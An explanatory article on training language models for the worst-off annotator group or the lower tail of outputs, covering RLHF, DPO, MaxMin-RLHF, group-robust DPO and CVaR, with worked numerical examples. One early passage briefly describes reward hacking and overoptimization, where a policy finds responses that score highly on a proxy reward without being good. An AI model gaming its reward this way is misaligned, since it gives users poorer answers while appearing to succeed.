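# Training language models for the worst-off group or the lower tail: what the experiments show

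## Averages, minimums and lower tails as training goals

Preference training usually begins after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Annotators read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The usual goal is to improve the average answer. Training can succeed by this measure even if one group of users likes the new answers less than the old ones, or if one answer in ten thousand does serious harm.

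Some methods replace the average with a worst case. Depending on the method, training raises the reward of the annotator group that currently fares worst, the lowest of several scores for an answer, or the mean score of the worst answers. Each method changes one part of the standard procedure.

### How preference training works

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good responses to produce the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. They then collect human comparisons of responses and use them to fit a separate reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, $\pi$, and write $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the probability it assigns to response $y$ given prompt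 $x$.

The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a hidden reward $r$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards split the votes evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better response 73% of them, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ so that the annotators' actual choices come out as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising

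$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing in this loss. Comparisons therefore fix the differences between rewards for a prompt and leave the zero point open, which causes trouble as soon as anyone sets one group's reward against another's.

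In the last step the policy maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the two diverge, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes it. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores one point higher than another, its relative probability rises by a factor of about 2.7 with $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 with $\beta=0.1$.

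The penalty matters because the reward model is only an estimate. A policy optimized strongly against it can find responses that score highly but aren't good. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes this as reward hacking. Researchers use the term overoptimization when the training score (the proxy reward) keeps rising while a better measure of quality (the gold reward) falls. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and shifts probability in small steps toward the ones that did better than expected.

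Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, give the derivation in a few lines. Turning the formula for the best policy around expresses the reward through the policy itself:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

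The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when an annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. Putting the expression into the reward model's loss leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

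Developers can minimise this loss directly on the preference pairs. It falls when the policy raises the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one.

### Worst cases over groups and over reward models

Each $\mathbb{E}$ in these formulas is an average that a more cautious measure could replace. For a loss that compares the policy's responses with an opponent's, Horwitz and colleagues list the possible replacements as the averages over prompts, sampled response pairs, annotators or groups, and the opponent. The experiments on worst-case training mostly concern annotator groups, reward models and outputs.

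Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model averages over groups even if no one intended it to. Suppose 80% of annotators pick $y_1$ over $y_2$ nine times in ten, and the other 20% pick $y_2$ nine times in ten. In the pooled data $y_1$ wins 74% of the comparisons, and a reward model that fits them gives $y_1$ a lead of about 1.05. A model fitted to either group alone would give that group's preferred response a lead of 2.2, so the minority's only effect on the pooled model is to reduce $y_1$'s lead from 2.2 to 1.05.

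Their remedy is to fit a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and train for the lowest:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

This is the max-min objective. Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how a society can turn many people's preferences into one decision. Under that rule, for which they cite Sen, society should maximise the utility of its worst-off individual. The formula is weaker than the rule in one respect, because it protects groups and does nothing for a poorly served individual within a well-served group.

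Training for the worst-off group also requires rewards that are comparable across groups, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't make them comparable. Adding one point to every reward of one group can change which group is worst off, even though no annotator's choices have changed. A convention therefore has to set the zero point. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which deals with a single reward, assumes that rewards average to zero over the responses in the data. With several groups, choosing the convention is partly an ethical decision.

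The max-min idea can also be applied to DPO. Ramesh and colleagues compute the DPO loss for each group and minimise the largest, which shifts the target slightly, from the group with the lowest reward to the group whose choices the policy fits worst. They call the method Group Robust Preference Optimization, or GRPO. Shao and colleagues, also in 2024, used the same abbreviation for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a PPO-like algorithm that samples several responses to one prompt and scores each against the others. The "group" in that algorithm is the set of responses, not a group of people. Shao's algorithm may be biased in the opposite direction, because its way of normalising rewards can favour majority preferences, according to *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026). Horwitz and colleagues, like many recent papers, mean Shao's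 algorithm when they write GRPO, so "group-robust DPO" is a safer name for the method of Ramesh and colleagues.

A minimum over reward models looks like the same formula but does a different job. Several reward models may stand for different goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and then the lowest score marks a real shortfall in one of them. Or they may be several estimates of one and the same reward, and then a wide spread between them is a sign that nobody knows how good the response is. Taking the lowest estimate is a form of pessimism that guards against overoptimization. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* follows Coste and colleagues (2023) in this, with a worst-case reward of the form

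$$r^{-}(x,y)=\min_{\ell}\,r_\ell(x,y)$$

for each single response. The position of the minimum makes a difference. Suppose two reward models score one response 1 and 0, and another response 0 and 1, and the policy gives each response half the time. Each model's average is 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. The minimum for each response is 0, so the average of the minimums is 0. A max-min objective over groups lets a group's gain on one response make up for its loss on another; a minimum for each response allows no such exchange.

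### The lower tail of the outputs

Averages over outputs have a similar weakness. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that highly safe responses can offset harmful ones in an average, so a model can satisfy a limit on expected harm and still occasionally produce severe harm. They are concerned with uses such as medical and legal advice, where even a small probability of severe harm may be too high. The minimum over all outputs would be a poor substitute for the average, because a language model gives some probability to almost any string of words. Researchers have instead used conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

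Its definition starts from a quantile. For a random reward $Z$, the quantile $q_\alpha$ is the smallest value $z$ for which at least a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes lie at or below $z$. CVaR averages the outcomes up to that point. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give the form that works for every distribution, under the name of tail mean:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Z\,\mathbf{1}\{Z\le q_\alpha\}\big]+q_\alpha\big(\alpha-\mathbb{P}[Z\le q_\alpha]\big)\Big)$$

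The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{Z\le q_\alpha\}$ is 1 for outcomes at or below the quantile and 0 for the rest. If many outcomes equal the quantile, the tail would hold more than a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so the last term removes the excess. CVaR approaches the ordinary mean as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the worst outcome as $\alpha$ approaches 0, so a smaller $\alpha$ is more risk-averse.

For example, policy A might have ten equally likely outputs, nine with reward 1.0 and one with reward −4, while policy B has ten equally likely outputs, all with reward 0.3. A's mean is (9 − 4)/10 = 0.5 and B's is 0.3, so training for the average favours A. At $\alpha=0.2$ the tail consists of the two worst outputs. For A these are the −4 and one of the 1.0s, with a mean of −1.5. B's tail mean is 0.3, so training for the tail favours B.

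The correction term changes the result in this example. A's quantile at 0.2 is 1.0, because only a tenth of the outputs lie below that value. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, and Liu and colleagues both print a shorter definition, the mean of all outcomes at or below the quantile. That definition would include all ten outputs and return 0.5. With the correction, the result is (0.5 + 1.0 × (0.2 − 1))/0.2 = −1.5. The two definitions agree for continuous distributions but can differ when several outputs are tied at the quantile. Such ties are rare when a reward model gives finely graded scores and common when a classifier gives only "safe" or "unsafe".

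The ranking depends on $\alpha$. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, A's CVaR is $1-0.5/\alpha$, so A ranks above B, whose CVaR is 0.3, when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.71, despite A's catastrophic outcome.

There is another way to write the same quantity, which goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. In terms of rewards it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-Z)_+\big]\right\}$$

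where $(\eta-Z)_+$ is the amount by which an outcome falls short of a threshold $\eta$, and zero for outcomes above it. For policy A at $\alpha=0.2$, a threshold of 0 has an expected shortfall of 0.4, and the expression comes to 0 − 0.4/0.2 = −2. A threshold of 1 has an expected shortfall of 0.5 and yields −1.5. At a threshold of 2 the nine good outputs fall short as well, and the value drops to −5.5. The maximum is −1.5, at $\eta=1$, as before. (Finance papers often work with losses, as does *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026); the tail is then the upper one and the maximum becomes a minimum.)

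The threshold form is convenient for training because it doesn't require sorting outputs to find the tail. Liu and colleagues, for example, train a small network to predict the threshold $\eta$ alongside the policy. Chaudhary and colleagues' risk-averse RLHF instead ranks a batch of outputs by reward and updates the policy on the lowest.

### Pooled tails and per-prompt tails

A language model's worst outputs can be defined as the worst across all prompts or the worst for each prompt. The first definition gives the pooled tail, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r(x,Y))$, where both the prompt $x$ and the response $Y$ are random. The second gives the per-prompt tail, $\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(r(x,Y))]$, which computes CVaR over the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts.

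Suppose two prompts are equally common. One is an abusive opening that the model has to continue, and its continuations score −3 half the time and −1 the other half. The other is an ordinary question, and its answers score 2 nine times in ten and −0.5 once in ten. At $\alpha=0.1$, the pooled tail is −3 and contains only continuations of the abuse. The per-prompt tail is the average of −3 and −0.5, or −1.75. If a developer removes every bad answer to the ordinary question, the per-prompt figure rises to −0.5 and the pooled figure stays at −3.

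Pooling thus focuses training on hard prompts, some of which may be hard because no good continuation exists. The per-prompt tail focuses it on the worst completions the model happens to sample for each prompt, including easy ones. The papers do not always distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues use the per-prompt tail and write the objective of risk-averse RLHF in that form too. But the algorithm Chaudhary and colleagues published for risk-averse RLHF uses a pooled tail, since it draws a batch of prompts, generates one completion for each, and keeps the lowest scores in the batch.

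### From the average to the worst group

CVaR can also be computed over people, with each person assigned the average reward of their group. Depending on the size of the tail, it then ranges from the average to the max-min objective. Suppose one group makes up 80% of the population and another 20%, the split used in the first simulation by Chakraborty and colleagues. Policy A gives the majority an average reward of 1.0 and the minority 0.0, while policy B gives them 0.6 and 0.5.

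| Level | Who is in the tail | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | everyone | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| α = 0.5 | the whole minority and 30 of the majority's 80 points | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| α = 0.2 | the minority only | 0.00 | 0.50 |

At $\alpha=1$ the measure is the weighted average, and A scores higher. At $\alpha=0.2$, the minority's share, it equals the reward of the worst group, and B scores higher, as under max-min. The order changes at $\alpha=0.45$, with B ahead below that value and A ahead above it. At $\alpha=0.5$, where the measure covers only the worse-off half of the population, A therefore still leads by 0.60 to 0.56, although it gives the minority no reward.

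*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) expresses CVaR as the lowest average that an adversary can produce by reweighting the outcomes, when no weight may exceed $1/\alpha$ and the weights average 1. At $\alpha=0.2$ the cap is 5, which is enough to raise a group with 20% of the population to 100% of the objective. At $\alpha=0.5$ the cap is 2, so the same group can count for at most 40%. A developer who wants CVaR to protect a small group therefore needs to know roughly how small the group is and set $\alpha$ no higher than its share. Max-min doesn't require this estimate, but a group of three annotators with unusual preferences can then steer the whole model.

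Raising the worst-off group's average does not protect that group from rare disasters. The minority's 0.5 under policy B is an average over outputs, and nine outputs at 1.0 with one at −4 also average 0.5. A policy can therefore satisfy the egalitarian formula and still give the worst-off group a catastrophic answer one time in ten.

### Three outcomes to watch

In both examples, choosing the more cautious option, B, over A lowers average reward, by 0.2 points for the ten outputs and by 0.22 for the two groups. Whether real training lowers average helpfulness by a comparable amount is an empirical question. Ramesh and colleagues concede that max-min might be "overly conservative" and lower average performance, while Horwitz and colleagues report robustness without a significant drop in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's.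 Win rate and mean reward are the two common measures of helpfulness. Mean reward is weaker evidence when it comes from the same reward model that guided the training, because it cannot reveal overoptimization.

Experiments on harmful outputs can train on one tail and report another. Chaudhary and colleagues train on the worst outputs of a batch, but their main results average the reward over the prompts that were most negative or toxic before the model added any text. A high average there means that the model handles difficult prompts well on average, but it doesn't show how bad the rarest completions are.

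Training stability is the remaining concern. At $\alpha=0.2$, a method that keeps only the lowest scores learns from one-fifth of the responses it generates, so its estimates are noisier. Horwitz and colleagues add that small-sample estimates of most risk measures are also biased, and that smaller training steps do not remove the bias. With a minimum over groups, the worst-off group can change from one update to the next, and the policy may swing between groups. Experimenters check for these problems by looking at reward curves during training, the spread of results across random seeds, and signs of degenerate text. Chaudhary and colleagues, for instance, checked whether their model had started repeating a single positive word.

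## What the mathematics predicts

The definitions settle part of the question of cost before anyone trains a model. Write $J_u(\pi)$ for group $u$'s average reward under a policy minus the KL penalty, and $w_u$ for the group's share of the population. Let $\pi_{\mathrm{avg}}$ be the policy with the highest weighted average of the $J_u$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{mm}}$ the policy with the highest minimum. Then

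$$\min_u J_u(\pi_{\mathrm{avg}})\;\le\;\min_u J_u(\pi_{\mathrm{mm}})\;\le\;\sum_u w_uJ_u(\pi_{\mathrm{mm}})\;\le\;\sum_u w_uJ_u(\pi_{\mathrm{avg}})$$

The first step holds because no policy has a higher minimum than $\pi_{\mathrm{mm}}$, the middle step because a minimum never exceeds an average, and the last because no policy has a higher average than $\pi_{\mathrm{avg}}$. A max-min policy's average can therefore equal that of the average-maximising policy but can't exceed it.

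A model trained for the worst-off group cannot do better on the average objective than a model trained on that objective, provided both use the same rewards, weights and KL penalty and both are optimised exactly. If an experiment reports a gain both for the worst-off group and on average, at least one of these conditions has failed.

### How an experiment can still report a gain on both

The usual baseline is RLHF with a pooled reward model, whose score is not the weighted average of the groups' rewards. Fitting the model averages the groups' choice probabilities, and probabilities compress strong preferences. Suppose 80% of annotators choose $y_1$ over $y_2$ 65% of the time, and the other 20% choose $y_2$ 99% of the time. Then $y_1$ wins 52.2% of the pooled comparisons, so the pooled model ranks it higher. But the weighted average of the groups' rewards favours $y_2$ by 0.42, because the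 majority's reward gap is only 0.62 in favour of $y_1$, while the minority's is 4.60 in favour of $y_2$.

In an example with $\beta=1$, the reference model gives both responses equal probability, and rewards average to zero within each group. After the KL penalty, the policy trained on the pooled reward has a weighted average of −0.010 and gives the minority −0.10. The max-min policy keeps the responses at equal probability and gives both groups 0. Its average and minimum are therefore both higher, although the policy that actually maximises the average would reach 0.022.

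Changing the groups' weights has a similar effect. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues average two groups' win rates equally, even for baselines trained on data with ten majority annotators for each minority annotator. A policy that gives up some majority reward for minority reward can beat a baseline on this equal average even if it would lose on an average weighted 10:1 toward the majority.

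The KL penalty also matters, because experimenters often report reward without it. Suppose the majority (80%) gives two responses a reward of 5 each, and the minority gives them 1 and 0. The average rewards differ by only 0.2, so at $\beta=1$ average training gives the better response a probability of 0.55. Max-min training uses only the minority's rewards and gives it a probability of 0.73. Without the penalty, the average reward is 4.15 under max-min training and 4.11 under average training. With the penalty, max-min training scores lower, at 4.04 against 4.10. A fair comparison thus needs the two policies' distances from the reference model as well as their rewards.

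Optimisation and generalisation can fail too. If the baseline stopped training too early, or overfitted the majority's data, a run with different weights may do better on new prompts for every group.

### What pooling costs a group

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on what a group loses under a pooled reward model, which they call an impossibility result. They measure the disagreement between two groups by total variation distance. For a single pair of responses this is the difference between the groups' probabilities of preferring $y_1$. A group's distinctiveness is then

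$$\epsilon=\mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\max_{k\neq u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j)$$

or how much further group $u$ lies from some group $j$ than any other group does. Their Lemma 1 concerns the parameters of the reward models, $\phi^*$ for the pooled model and $\phi_u^*$ for the group's own:

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

Here $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the feedback and $D$ is a limit on the size of the features from which the reward model computes its score. The theorem carries this over to the policy. It defines the alignment gap as the difference in $J_u$ between the policy trained for group $u$ alone and the policy trained on the pooled reward, and gives the bound

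$$\text{gap}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}$$

The constant $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and $L_\pi$ depends on the lowest probability the policies give to any response. The bound grows as the group becomes more distinctive and shrinks as the group's share rises.

The gap equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the pooled policy to the group's own best policy, so it can be calculated exactly for small examples. In the 80:20 population, the two groups prefer opposite responses, each nine times in ten. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference model, the majority's gap is 0.10 and the minority's is 1.16. If the groups were of equal size, each would have a gap of 0.51.

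The proof assumes that rewards are linear in bounded features, that the data are unlimited, and that no response has a probability below some positive floor. It also requires a single group that is furthest from the rest. If three groups disagree with one another equally, $\epsilon$ is zero and the bound is trivial, although one reward model can't fit all three. The proof also assumes that the pooled model matches the groups' averaged preferences exactly. This is usually false when there are many responses, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry models is generally not a Bradley-Terry model.

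The published version corrects the proof of Lemma 1, in which Rui Yang and Han Zhao had found an error. The theorem contains another mistake. Its proof needs the square of Lemma 1's bound but squares only the denominator, not the numerator $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. The numerator is at most 1, so the printed bound is larger than the one the argument supports. For the minority in the example, the numerator is 0.64 and its square is 0.41. The direction of the result still holds, but the formula can't be used to estimate the size of the loss.

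Max-min training does not solve the problem either, because a single policy always leaves at least one group with a gap when the groups' preferences are opposed. In the same example, the max-min policy gives both responses equal probability, which leaves each group with a gap of 0.51. The minority's gap falls by more than half, while the majority's grows fivefold.

### Max-min as a choice of weights

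The max-min problem has a second form that shows what its solution looks like. The lowest of several numbers is also their lowest weighted average, so the minimum over groups can become a minimum over weights $\lambda_u$ that are non-negative and sum to one. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, which allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. For fixed weights, what remains is ordinary RLHF with the reward $\sum_u\lambda_ur_u$, and its best policy has the exponential form from the standard procedure. Substituting that policy gives

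$$\max_\pi\min_uJ_u(\pi)=\min_{\lambda}\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_u\lambda_ur_u(x,y)\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side is called the dual. The function inside its minimum is the logarithm of the rescaling factor $Z(x)$, called a log-partition function, and is convex in the weights. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) derive the same kind of function for the related problem of raising one reward while keeping safety scores above set margins. There, the main reward has a fixed weight of one and each safety score can have any non-negative weight.

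The function's slope in the direction of $\lambda_u$ is group $u$'s average reward under the current policy. Minimising the function therefore moves weight away from well-off groups until every group that still has weight receives the same reward. Ordinary RLHF would thus produce a max-min policy if given one particular set of group weights, and the method adds a way to find those weights.

Consider two responses, a uniform reference model and $\beta=1$. Group A gives the responses rewards of 1 and 0, and group B gives them 0 and 1. With weight $\lambda$ on A, the dual function is

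$$\log\frac{e^{\lambda}+e^{1-\lambda}}{2}$$

It is lowest at $\lambda=\tfrac12$, where it equals 0.5. The policy then gives each response half the probability, so both groups get 0.5. With weights of 80:20, the policy gives A's favourite a probability of about 0.65, so A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.35. The 80:20 weighted average is then 0.587, compared with 0.5 for max-min. After the KL penalty, the values are 0.544 and 0.5.

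For any fixed policy, the minimum over weights puts all the weight on the worst-off group, but the final solution can divide the weight between groups, as it does in the example. Putting all the weight on A there produces a policy that gives A 0.73 and B 0.27, which makes B the worse-off group, and the dual function equals 0.62, well above its minimum. The final solution puts all the weight on one group only if that group remains the worst off under the policy trained for it alone, as does the minority with rewards of 1 and 0 beside a majority that always gets 5.

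Changing the zero point can cause this. If all of B's rewards rise by half a point, A is worst off even under its own best policy. All the weight then moves to A, and the probability of B's favourite response falls from 50% to 27%.

Max-min lowers average reward by an amount that depends on $\beta$ and on whether a compromise response exists. The table extends the example to a weaker KL penalty, then adds a third response that gives both groups a reward of 0.7. All figures are rewards before the penalty.

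| Case | Average training: A | Average training: B | Average training: 80:20 average | Max-min: each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, β = 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Two responses, β = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Compromise added, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

With a strong penalty, both policies stay near the reference model and differ little. With a weak penalty, average training almost always produces the majority's favourite response, and the average score lost by using max-min training instead rises from 0.09 to 0.30. Making a compromise response available reduces this loss to 0.11. Average training rarely produces the compromise, because the majority's favourite scores slightly higher on the weighted average. Experiments should therefore show a larger loss when groups want opposite things than when they only rank good answers differently.

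Ramesh and colleagues propose a compromise objective that gives weight $1-\chi$ to the average loss and $\chi$ to the worst group's loss. In the dual, $\chi$ limits how far the group weights can move from their starting values. If we apply the same idea to rewards in the two-response example, starting from 80:20, B's weight can rise to $0.2+0.8\chi$. This limit reaches one half at $\chi=0.375$, and every higher setting, including an even split of $\chi=0.5$, returns the full max-min policy. Ramesh and colleagues leave the tuning of $\chi$ to future work.

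Because the dual has only one variable per group, a developer can minimise it on stored reward scores and then train the model once, with fixed weights. Huang and colleagues do this for a single safety constraint and compare the safety improvement predicted by the formula with that of the trained models. Six of the eight predictions lie within the confidence intervals for the trained models, one of them right at the edge. The other two are slightly too low, for example 1.20 against an interval of 1.24 to 1.91. These results are good support for the exact formulas with one constraint, but they don't test a minimum over groups.

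### When the prompt names the group

A and B conflict because the prompt doesn't show which group is asking. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's name to the prompt, so an unrestricted policy can serve each group without trading it against the other. They prove that the ordinary optimum is then also a max-min optimum. In the example with $\beta=1$, the policy would give each group its favourite response 73% of the time, and each would get 0.73.

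The converse doesn't hold. Once the worst-off group has its best possible policy, the minimum can't rise further, and the max-min objective doesn't depend on how well the other groups do above that level. Max-min training can therefore match average training for the worst-off group and still produce worse results for the others.

If the prompt names the group, any advantage of group-robust DPO must come from limits that the theorem doesn't cover. The model may use the same parameters for every group, so that learning one group's preferences worsens its fit to another's. One group may have too little data, or training may stop before the loss reaches its minimum. This reasoning applies to Ramesh and colleagues' experiment on opinions from five countries, because its prompts name the country.

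Training on the worst loss can favor a group whose loss is high because its annotators disagree with each other, which more training can't change. Suppose one group's annotators agree on a choice only 60% of the time and another's agree 90% of the time. Even a perfect model of their preferences has an average DPO loss of 0.67 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. Group-robust DPO can then keep adding weight to the first group after there is nothing left to learn from it.

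### What the convergence theorems cover

An optimum on paper is of little use if training doesn't reach it. Ramesh and colleagues train the policy and the group weights in alternation. Each step draws a preference pair, with larger groups drawn more often, and raises the weight of the pair's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss. The algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to one and updates the policy in proportion to the group's new weight. Both updates correct for group size. After $T$ steps, the expected excess of the worst group's loss over its minimum is at most

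$$2\sqrt{10\cdot\frac{N}{\min_gN_g}\cdot\frac{B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+K\,B_l^2\ln K}{T}}$$

where $N$ is the number of preference pairs, $N_g$ the number from group $g$, and $K$ the number of groups. The constants $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_l$ limit the size of the parameters, the steepness of the loss and the loss itself. The error is thus of order $T^{-1/2}$, and halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The smallest group matters as well. If it supplies 1% of the data instead of 20%, the same guarantee takes twenty times as many steps. Drawing all groups equally often would remove this dependence, but Ramesh and colleagues kept the size-based version because they found it the most numerically stable.

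The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the parameters. The DPO loss is convex for log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters up to the rescaling term. This corresponds to fine-tuning only the last layer of a language model. Full fine-tuning changes every layer, which makes the loss non-convex, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also applies only to the average of the parameters over all steps, while the algorithm as printed returns the parameters of the last step. Huang and colleagues point out that even in convex problems, alternating methods of this type need not converge at the last step. The bound is on the loss for the preference data used in training, so it does not guarantee low loss on new prompts.

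Chakraborty and colleagues do not prove that their algorithm converges. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest reward and takes a PPO step for that group alone. In the A and B example, the right weights are one half each, and the algorithm can approximate them only by switching between the groups.

CVaR over outputs is harder to optimise than the minimum over groups, even for an unrestricted policy. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a group's average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the minimum over groups is concave and every local maximum is global. The threshold form of CVaR takes a maximum over linear functions, which makes it convex in the probabilities, so an optimiser can get stuck at a local maximum that is not global.

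Suppose a policy always gives a mediocre answer with reward 0.5, a better answer has reward 1, and $\alpha=0.1$. CVaR, the average reward of the worst tenth of outputs, is then 0.5. If the policy moves half its probability to the better answer, the worst tenth still consists of mediocre answers, so CVaR stays at 0.5. It rises only when the better answer has more than 90% of the probability. Small improvements therefore don't raise CVaR, and without the KL penalty the training signal is zero.

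Liu and colleagues allow for this difficulty in their convergence result for a risk-conditioned method, which trains one policy for a whole range of risk levels. They prove that, under technical assumptions, the method converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the objective to first order. The mediocre policy is one such point. The error is again of order $T^{-1/2}$, but it measures how far the method is from being stationary, not how far it is from the best policy. Unlike the theorem for group-robust DPO, the result doesn't confine training to the last layer, but it also doesn't guarantee reaching an optimum.

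A further theorem by Liu and colleagues covers risk levels between those used in training. If the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible CVaR at every training level, and neighbouring levels are at most $h$ apart, then it is within $\varepsilon+2Lh$ of the best possible CVaR at any level in the range, where $L$ reflects how fast CVaR can change with $\alpha$. But the theorem assumes the policy is nearly optimal at the training levels, which convergence to a stationary point does not guarantee.

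The constant can also be large at strict risk levels. For the policy with nine outputs at 1.0 and one at −4, CVaR rises from −4 to −1.5 between $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, but only from 0.44 to 0.5 between 0.9 and 1. Evenly spaced training levels therefore give the weakest assurance at strict risk levels, so a developer concerned with rare harms would want to space the levels more closely there.

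## Experiments with simulated annotator groups

Experimenters can most easily check whether a method helps the worst-off group when they already know what each group wants. Some researchers therefore replace human annotators with fixed rules or another language model. One simulated group might always choose the shorter of two answers and another the more cheerful one, and the experimenter chooses the relative size of each group. After training, the experimenter can use the same rules to score the new model's answers for each group.

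Chakraborty and colleagues used both kinds of simulated annotator to test MaxMin-RLHF, their method for the max-min objective.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

The method doesn't need group labels. It only needs to know which comparisons came from the same annotator and how many groups to look for. It starts with one reward model per group and alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation. One step assigns each annotator $h$ to the reward model that best explains that annotator's choices:

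$$u(h)=\arg\max_u\prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_h}\sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w)-r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}_h$ holds the comparisons that annotator $h$ made. The other step refits each reward model on the comparisons of the annotators now assigned to it. The two steps repeat until they converge.

Multiplying the probabilities of an annotator's choices makes the assignment more reliable as the annotator judges more pairs. Suppose one reward model gives each choice a probability of 0.6 and the other gives each 0.5. The first model's product is only 1.2 times the second's after one comparison, but about 6 times after ten and more than 200 times after thirty. Each annotator counts fully toward one group, even if they judged only one pair and the result was ambiguous.

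The algorithm then trains the policy in rounds. In each round it measures the policy's average reward under every reward model and takes one PPO step, with the KL penalty, to raise the lowest average. Picking the lowest means comparing scores from reward models fitted on separate data. The Bradley-Terry model does not fix the zero point of each model's scores, and the algorithm as printed has no step that puts them on a common scale.

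### Short and cheerful film reviews

In the smaller test, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, continued film reviews from IMDb. A sentiment classifier simulated the 80% of annotators who cared only about whether a review was positive, and a length count simulated the 20% who cared only about whether it was short.

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on a single reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons. The trained model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Because the researchers scored both models with the classifier and the length count rather than the learned reward models, overoptimization of a reward model can't explain the improvement.

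The conflict here is mild, because a short, positive review satisfies everyone. Average training should favour such reviews too, since the majority loses nothing when reviews are short. It produced long ones instead, which suggests that the pooled reward model barely reflected the minority's preference. The test therefore provides little evidence about groups that want opposite things.

### Groups played by GPT-4

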